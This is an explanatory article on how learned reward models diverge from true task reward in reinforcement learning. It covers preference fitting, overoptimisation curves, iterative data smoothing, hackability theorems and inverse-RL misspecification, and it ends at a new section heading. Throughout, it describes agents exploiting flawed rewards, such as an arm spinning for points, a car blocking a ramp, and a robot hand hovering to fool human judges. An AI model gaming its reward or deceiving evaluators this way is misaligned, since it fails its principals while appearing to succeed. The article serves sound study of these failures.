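# Mismatch between learned reward models and true task reward in reinforcement learning agents

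## What a reward model is and how it can differ from the true task reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn higher numbers. For many tasks nobody can write down a reward function that captures what they want, so engineers fit one to data, most often people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. The result, called a reward model or learned reward, stands in for the true reward, which measures what the owner of the task wants. A reward model can agree with the true reward on nearly every pair of attempts that researchers set aside for testing and still give far too high a score to behaviour that appears only later, during training, so that the agent earns high scores while failing the task.

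### The terms, on a robot arm

Reacher, a standard simulated task, consists of an arm with two joints and a target within its reach. At every step the agent receives the state (joint angles and speeds, the positions of the fingertip and the target) and chooses an action, which here is a turning force at each joint. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. One run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the return as

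$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For the true reward in Reacher, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used the distance to the target and the force spent, both with a minus sign:

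$$r = -\lVert \text{fingertip} - \text{target} \rVert - \lVert \text{action} \rVert^2.$$

An arm that rests with its tip 0.1 units from the target and applies no force earns −0.1 at each step, or −5 over fifty steps without discounting. An arm resting with its tip exactly on the target earns 0. One can also use a coarser success metric, which is 1 if the tip reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

The same terms apply to language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and a complete answer as a trajectory. This leaves the reward as the only part of the problem without an obvious definition.

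### How people fit a reward

Reacher's formula fits on one line, but a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these two tasks to explain why anyone would learn a reward. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg without being able to define one in terms of a robot's sensors or steer the robot's joints by hand. That person could in principle score everything the robot does, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch. Instead, people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model, which is a function trained to predict their judgements, scores the rest.

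The current policy generates trajectories by moving the arm, perhaps almost at random at first. A person then watches two clips from these trajectories and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Next, supervised training fits a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, adjusting it until its numbers, summed over each clip, predict people's choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the network's output as though it were the real reward.

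The improved policy produces new trajectories, people compare those, and the cycle repeats. Training can go wrong without this repetition. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. With language models, engineers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence.

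*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers a person's goals from their choices. Christiano and colleagues (2017) brought preference fitting to deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks serve as both policy and reward model. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents performed nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Casper and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with popularising the procedure that developers later used for large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

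### From choices to numbers

A comparison carries no number, so the fitting needs an assumption that links choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the learned reward summed over trajectory $A$. The chance that a person prefers $B$ to $A$ is then

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp r(B)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(r(B) - r(A))\bigr)}.$$

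Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a set of pairs in which the person chose $B$ is

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log P(B \succ A).$$

Suppose the network gives one run of the arm a total of −4 and another −6. The difference is 2, and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will choose the first run 88% of the time. If the person does choose it, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if the person chooses the other run, it adds 2.13. Totals of 104 and 102 would give the same prediction and the same loss, because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 5 from a reward model is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other behaviour, so Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards before training on them. They compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

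"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also changes the Bradley–Terry formula slightly. Under the standard formula, the chance that a person chooses the option with the lower reward shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows, but real people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. The paper therefore assumes that one answer in ten is random.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and cover every possible piece of behaviour. The proof relies on human error, because how often people pick the worse clip shows how much worse it is. If the labellers never erred, the comparisons would show only how the clips rank.

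Reward models can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acts well, or nearly well, under some unknown reward, and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues showed that a perfect expert's behaviour leaves the reward largely undetermined, because any reward with the same best actions explains it equally well. The inferior actions can have any values below the best. People can also rate each clip directly, and the network then learns to match the ratings by least squares. Christiano and colleagues tried this with each clip's true total reward in place of human ratings. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. They had chosen comparisons because people found it much easier to compare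 clips consistently than to score them consistently.

### Three ways to misjudge a failure

The table gives invented scores for five runs of the arm. All but one are failed behaviours under the success metric.

| Run of the arm | Success metric | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Tip settles on the target | 1 | 6 |
| Tip stops 10 cm short | 0 | 1 |
| Tip stops 10 cm too far | 0 | 3 |
| Arm folded and still | 0 | 0 |
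| Arm folded and spinning | 0 | 12 |

Stopping short and overshooting by the same distance are equally bad, yet one scores 1 and the other 3. This is oversensitivity. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that two scores differ by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$ although the true utility $u$ is the same:

$$P\bigl(|r(a) - r(b)| > \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr).$$

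Some mismatch with the true reward is nearly unavoidable in a reward model that outputs real numbers. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over a range, its scores for two equally good behaviours will differ by more than a tenth of that range 81% of the time. How much this matters depends on how large the differences are and how the agent can exploit them.

The folded arm shows a second inconsistency. It fails in the same way whether it is still or spinning, and the true reward does not include joint speed, but the reward model adds 12 points for spinning. Incidental features like joint speed often get into a reward model because they were correlated with good behaviour in the training data.

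The worst error is that the spinning arm scores 6 points higher than the arm that does the job. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a predicted chance of more than 99% that people would choose the spinning arm. An agent that maximises this reward will learn to spin, as one did with its arm folded in the Reacher experiments of Tien and colleagues. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low error on test data but an agent trained on it behaves poorly under the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the broader term misspecification for any case where a substitute reward fails to preserve the true order of preference.

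Preference accuracy can miss all three. If the test pairs leave out the spinning arm, the model in the table ranks every pair correctly, with the successful arm first and the folded arm last. Its oversensitivity doesn't lower its accuracy either, because a tie has no right answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define ranking accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, only over examples in which one answer is truly better than the rest, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

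### When failures should score differently

A reward model that scores two failed attempts differently may be correct. Reacher's distance formula gives an arm that stops 2 cm from the target a higher reward than one that stops 20 cm away, although the success metric gives both 0. Whether the difference in scores is an error depends on which measure the task's owner intends as the true reward.

A graded score can guide learning even when only success counts. This is called reward shaping. An agent that almost never succeeds by chance learns little from a reward that is almost always 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the more general point that training improves the true reward only slowly if the reward barely varies across the starting policy's outputs, however accurate the reward model is. Christiano and colleagues saw the benefit of graded feedback in the driving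 game Enduro, where agents rarely overtake another car by random exploration. Their labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on those judgements outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm.

Rewarding some failures more than others does harm when it changes which behaviour earns the most reward, as with the spinning arm. It can also do harm when success still has the top score, as Shang and colleagues show for policy gradient methods, the algorithms that developers mostly use to train language models. In their simplest setting, the weight that the policy puts on an output grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For example, a success might be worth 1, a near miss 0.8 and everything else −1. If the starting policy succeeds 1% of the time and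 produces the near miss 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The weight on success then grows at 0.01 × 1.62, about 0.016, while the weight on the near miss grows at 0.2 × 1.42, about 0.28, which is more than seventeen times as fast. The policy comes to produce mostly the near miss and stays there for a long time. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if success is rare enough at the start.

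They then tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as beginning with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point only if both were satisfied. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, it could end up satisfying only the easier one under the half-point reward, but could learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. When it started out about equally good at the two, either reward tended to work. In some cases where it started out uneven, however, the half-point reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

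By the same analysis, many errors in scoring failures are harmless. A failure that scores below the policy's average generally gains no probability during training, so the size of the error in its score hardly matters. Errors about outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, but this second guarantee is weak for long training runs, because the probability below which it applies shrinks exponentially with training time. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single input and exact gradients, and an agent that takes many steps is much further from that setting than a language model that gives one answer.

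### Two neighbouring problems

A hand-written reward can be wrong too. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, and in five cases the agents ended with low true reward. In one case, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed, and the agent controls a car waiting to join a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which raised both the average speed and the average commute time. Here the designer chose the wrong measure, and anyone can find the mistake by reading the formula. A reward model has no such formula to read, and it can be wrong even when every label is right, as in the main experiments of Tien and colleagues, who took their labels from the true reward. It is harder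 to separate a badly chosen measure from a learning error when the labels are misleading. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object because the people judging flat images could not tell this from a grasp. In that case, the reward model may have fitted its labels well.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game CoinRun, where the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.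 In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was penalised repeatedly.

Both problems can start from a coincidence in the training data, which the reward model picks up in the case of the spinning arm and the policy picks up in the case of the CoinRun agent. An engineer can tell the two problems apart by scoring the failed behaviour with the reward that trained the agent. Running past the coin earns nothing, whereas spinning earns more than reaching the target. The check is less clear when both problems occur at once, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes is entirely possible. The failed behaviour may then score low even on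 a faulty reward model, and an engineer who relied on that score alone would blame only the policy.

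## Theory: how limited preference data distort the values of failures

A reward model can give a failure a very wrong score when people have compared it with another option only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the agent chooses once from a fixed set of options. Option 1 succeeds and has a true reward of 1, while options 2 and 3 fail and have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2 but only one between options 1 and 3. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they prefer option 1 to either failure with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, and prefer the failure with probability about 0.27.

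### One comparison and an infinite reward

The fit works well for options 1 and 2. In a typical sample, option 1 wins 731 of the 1,000 comparisons. If $d$ is the learned reward of option 1 minus that of option 2, these comparisons contribute a loss of

$$L(d) = -731 \log \sigma(d) - 269 \log \sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Raising $d$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.731$, which gives $d = 1.0$, the true difference. Sampling error would usually move this estimate by less than 0.15.

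The lone comparison between options 1 and 3 contributes one term to the loss. Suppose option 3 happens to win, and let $g$ be its learned reward minus that of option 1. This term is then $-\log \sigma(g)$, which is 0.69 at $g = 0$, 0.018 at $g = 4$ and 0.00005 at $g = 10$. It keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite $g$ minimizes it, and the fit drives option 3's reward towards plus infinity. If option 1 wins instead, the fit drives option 3's reward towards minus infinity. In practice, the reward stays finite because training stops, but its size depends on how long the training ran.

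With probability 0.73, then, option 3 gets the lowest score. This is also an error, and an extreme case of oversensitivity, because options 2 and 3 are equally bad. But it doesn't harm an agent that picks the highest-scoring option, which is still option 1. With probability 0.27, option 3 gets the highest score and the agent fails every time. This risk grows with the number of rarely compared failures. If people compare each of ten failures with option 1 once, the chance that they prefer at least one failure to option 1 is $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or about 96%.

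Testing on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions would hardly reveal the problem. Only one in 1,001 would involve option 3, so ranking it first lowers preference accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. The test loss is more informative in principle, because it grows without limit as $g$ grows, but even at $g = 10$ it rises only from 0.582 to 0.589.

### Why more data may not help

A standard theorem seems to promise that such errors disappear. Fix the probability with which each pair of options comes up for comparison, and fix one option's reward at zero, since comparisons determine only differences. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the fitted rewards $\hat r$ converge to the true rewards $r^*$. That is, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

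$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P\Bigl(\max_a |\hat r(a) - r^*(a)| \ge \epsilon\Bigr) = 0.$$

The pairs need only link every option to every other through a chain of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also give a second theorem. For any $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount. With the same probability in that problem, an agent that picks the option with the highest learned reward gets 0 when it could have had 1.

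The two theorems are compatible because they set the sample size and the rarity of comparisons with option 3 in a different order. The consistency theorem fixes the rarity first and then lets the data grow. If one comparison in 1,000 includes option 3, a million comparisons will contain about 1,000 of them, which is plenty. The overfitting theorem fixes the number of comparisons, $n$, first and then makes the comparison with option 3 a one-in-$n$ event, so even a million comparisons contain only about one. The chance of exactly one is $(1 - 1/n)^{n-1}$, or about 0.37, and the chance that option 3 wins it is 0.27, so the chance that both happen is about 0.10.

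Which theorem matters more in practice depends on whether additional comparisons involve old options or new ones. With language models the options are mostly new, since two answers longer than a few words are rarely identical. Zhu and colleagues built their example to imitate this kind of data, where the number of comparisons is not much larger than the number of things to learn and some options are compared more often than others. But their model gives each option a separate reward, whereas a neural network scores an answer partly by its resemblance to others. That might correct one freak comparison or spread its error to every similar answer, and the theorem covers neither possibility.

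The 0.27 in Zhu and colleagues' example comes entirely from noise in people's choices, but a reward model can also mislead an agent when every label is correct, as it did in the experiments of Tien and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the poor fit to rarely compared options the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimisation. They acknowledge in their conclusion that bias in the data may also contribute.

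### Softening the labels

One remedy from bandit theory is pessimism, which subtracts a margin from each learned reward, using larger margins for options with fewer comparisons. It has a guarantee if the rewards have a known bound and people compare the best option often enough. Without a bound, it may do little, because an infinite reward stays infinite after subtracting a finite margin. The margin is also hard to compute for a neural network.

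Another remedy is to stop training early. Zhu and colleagues proved that if all options start with the same reward, a single step of gradient descent gives each one a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 3 won its only comparison, the totals are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Option 1 correctly ranks first, but option 3 still scores well above option 2, which is equally bad. This may partly explain why developers have often trained reward models for only one epoch (one pass through the data), after which the loss on test data tends to rise. But the sizes of these rewards reflect how often people compared each option, so they can be far from the true rewards.

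Iterative data smoothing is meant to keep the protection of early stopping while still estimating the well-covered differences accurately. Every option again starts with the same reward. Each comparison $i$ between options $a_i$ and $a_i'$ starts with a label $y_i$ of 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. Each round then makes two changes. It first takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ to fit the reward model to the current labels. Then it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

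$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\, y_i + \beta\, P_{\hat r}(a_i \succ a_i').$$

The method depends on the relative speeds of these two changes. A pair's learned difference in reward changes at a speed proportional to how often the pair occurs in the data, but all labels change at the same speed $\beta$. Suppose people compared two options once, and only with each other. The difference in reward starts at 0, so the model predicts 0.5 while the label is 1. Suppose also that each round moves the label by 0.001 times the gap between label and prediction, and the difference in reward by 0.0001 times that gap. Label and prediction meet when the label has fallen to about 0.51 and the difference in reward has risen to only 0.05, whereas ordinary fitting would increase the difference without limit. For a pair with 1,000 comparisons, of which one option won 731, the difference moves 1,000 times as fast.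 It reaches about 0.9 within 200 rounds, close to the true value of 1, before the labels have moved far.

The step sizes therefore have to suit the data. In the equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse the method, the rewards for a pair with mixed results settle only when they are equal. The estimates for common pairs are good only for a period between the start of training and that point, so someone has to stop the training in time. The method also cannot distinguish a rarely compared failure from a rarely compared success, and it keeps both near their starting value.

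In simulated bandits with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, ordinary fitting and pessimism both overfitted, while the loss under data smoothing fell until it levelled off. The comparison of the resulting policies used a single random seed. Zhu and colleagues also tested language reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on dialogue data, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and serve as the true reward. Ordinary fitting began to overfit after one or two epochs, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model lost true reward within a few thousand steps. With data smoothing, the true reward kept rising throughout training. These runs replaced 70% of each label after every epoch and went back to the best saved version of the model, so they are stronger evidence that the recipe works than that the argument about the two speeds explains why.

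### How more training turns a wrong score into failure

A learned reward can be wrong about a failure without any immediate effect, because the starting policy hardly ever produces it. Suppose that training maximises the learned reward with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If training fully succeeds, the resulting policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, \exp(\lambda \hat r(a))}{\sum_{b} \pi_0(b)\, \exp(\lambda \hat r(b))},$$

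where a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and hence stronger optimisation. This operation is known as exponential tilting. In the three-option problem, let the starting policy choose the options with probabilities 0.3, 0.699 and 0.001, and let the learned rewards be 1, 0 and 4. The first two are correct, and the third comes from one unlucky comparison and a limited amount of training.

| $\lambda$ | Option 1 (succeeds) | Option 2 (fails) | Option 3 (fails) | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
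|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 3.88 | 0.04 | 6.5 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from option 2 to option 1, which raises the true reward. Option 3 starts 300 times less likely than option 1 but gains on it by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, for each unit of $\lambda$, and catches up at $\lambda = 1.9$. The true reward peaks before that, at about 0.56 when $\lambda$ is near 1.36. At that point the average learned reward passes option 1's score of 1, so option 1, the successful option, is below average from then on and loses probability. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used on its own to detect the decline in true reward.

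If option 3 had lost its comparison and ended up at −4, the true reward would rise steadily and reach 0.90 at $\lambda = 3$.

### The first measured curves

People had often noticed this rise and fall, but measuring it takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

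With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell.

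The amount of data also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a substantial gain that training four times on the same comparisons did not. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not raise the policy's gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

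Random error in the scores is not enough to make the true reward fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score selects partly for noise, and the true reward improves by only a fraction of the apparent gain. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. It is always positive, so the true reward would keep rising. A fall requires errors that are much larger for some kinds of answer than for others, as with option 3. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Since the gold model's labels contained no noise, their results also show that overoptimisation can occur without random errors in human labelling.

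### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. The learner sees $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. However it uses the data, its average gain in true reward over the starting policy satisfies

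$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only $K$. The starting policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so the reward of that choice is a random draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. An inequality from information theory then shows that a policy at KL divergence $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. The best choice of $t$ gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

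The second limit uses only $M$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and because the rewards are independent, they carry no information about any other answer. Choosing an answer that people never compared therefore brings no gain on average. At best, the policy picks the best relevant answer in the data, out of at most about $2pM$. The largest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which gives the limit after a small correction for prompts with no relevant answer in the data.

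Because of the logarithm, this ceiling rises slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant, so that $p = 1$, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, a 37% increase from 500 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons, in which about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers are each compared once with every other, can come within a constant factor of the ceiling. The same ceiling holds when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and so contain errors. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let $K$ grow roughly in line with $\log(pM)$, since a larger KL budget lets the policy change in ways the data do not inform.

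The theorem limits the gain, but it doesn't show that the true reward must fall once $K$ passes this point. In the proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable, the learned reward of each answer is its expected true reward given the data. A policy that maximises this expected reward can stop improving, but on average it never gets worse. The true reward can fall on average only if the fitting method gives too much weight to small amounts of data, as the ordinary fit does for option 3.

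Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained reward models based on Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, selected answers with each trained model by best-of-$N$, and recorded the highest average score from the 70B model at any $N$. For ten versions of the smallest model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits for the larger models were nearly as good, at 98.9% and 97.2%, and exponential tilting in place of best-of-$N$ gave similar figures.

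These results are good evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons falls off steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a curve in $\log M$ has almost the same shape over this range of $M$. That curve explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and with noisy labels it fitted that model slightly better than the predicted curve did (95.4% against 95.1%). Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment measures how well a reward model carries over to new prompts, whereas in the theory comparisons help only with the answers that appear in them. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing the law on trained policies for later work.

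Both studies measure agreement with another reward model, which misses two kinds of error. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can differ from what people want, for instance when an answer only appears to be good. If the gold model scores such an answer highly, the experiment counts it as a success. Reward models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a small one may agree with a large one more closely than with people. The curves may therefore make optimisation look safer than it is.

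### Which imperfect rewards are safe

Since a finite set of comparisons will always leave some error, it would help to know which errors can never mislead an agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this in terms of pairs of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

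$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement under the learned reward can ever reduce the true one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A substitute reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom,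 worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

The safe cases disappear if the robot may randomize its actions. Suppose the substitute reward ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under either reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the substitute reward and 1.5 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these policies differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if all random policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

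The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can pick one of two policies at random at the start and then stick to it. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. If the agent picks the best policy with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise, its return under each reward rises steadily with $q$. Any third policy has the same return as this mixture at some value $q_1$ under the first reward and some value $q_2$ under the second. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ differed, a mixture with $q$ halfway between them would have a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies the same way. A different argument extends the result to policies that respond only to the current state, and to the set of policies within any fixed distance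 of the best return. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable substitute that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The finite case is of little help for language models, because they choose their words at random. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second requires a very strict definition of safety. A learned reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the disagreement and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The learned rewards 1, 0 and −4 in the three-option problem are hackable because a policy that chooses option 1 a tenth of the time and option 3 otherwise has a higher true reward than one that always chooses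 option 2, but a much lower learned reward. Yet maximising those learned rewards leads to option 1. Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they suggest weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them.

### Inferring rewards with the wrong model of people

All the results on fitting so far assume that people choose the way the learning algorithm expects. If they don't, the learned reward can be wrong even with unlimited data. Most of the theory on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far real behaviour can depart from what the algorithm assumes before the inferred reward is wrong.

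If the algorithm assumes that people always act optimally, it has no guarantee about the reward it infers when they depart from optimality in any way. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann rationality, where people may take any action, but the probability of each action grows exponentially with the future reward it can bring. Under this assumption, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as people take the best action more often than any other. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including the failures relative to one another, only if people follow the Boltzmann rule itself, although the algorithm may be wrong about how noisy they are.

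None of the standard rules is robust to a mistake about how people discount later rewards. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, does not change the behaviour of someone who plans with discount $\gamma$. The gain on entering a state cancels the loss, after discounting, on leaving it. An algorithm that assumes a discount of 0.98 therefore cannot determine whether the reward includes such a term with $\gamma = 0.98$. If the person's real discount is 0.99 and an agent plans with this value, the gain and loss no longer cancel, and each visit to a state adds $-0.01\,\Phi(s)$ to the return, before discounting for when the visit happens. If $\Phi$ is −1,000 for some failed state, each visit to it is worth an extra 10 points.

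Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, making the mistake about the discount smaller doesn't limit the damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the damage by a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1. However close the assumed discount is to the real one, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same is true of any mistake about how actions change the state. Small errors in the observed behaviour are worse, because under Boltzmann rationality and similar rules the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 1.

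These are worst-case results over every possible reward function, and an algorithm biased toward simple or small rewards would be unlikely to assign a state a value of −1,000 without evidence. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards can remove some of the bad cases. For example, if only one transition in the task carries any reward, a wrong discount no longer affects which policies are best. The restriction helps only if the set includes the true reward, which the person choosing the set usually can't check.

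## Theory: how the shape of a reward changes which behaviour is best

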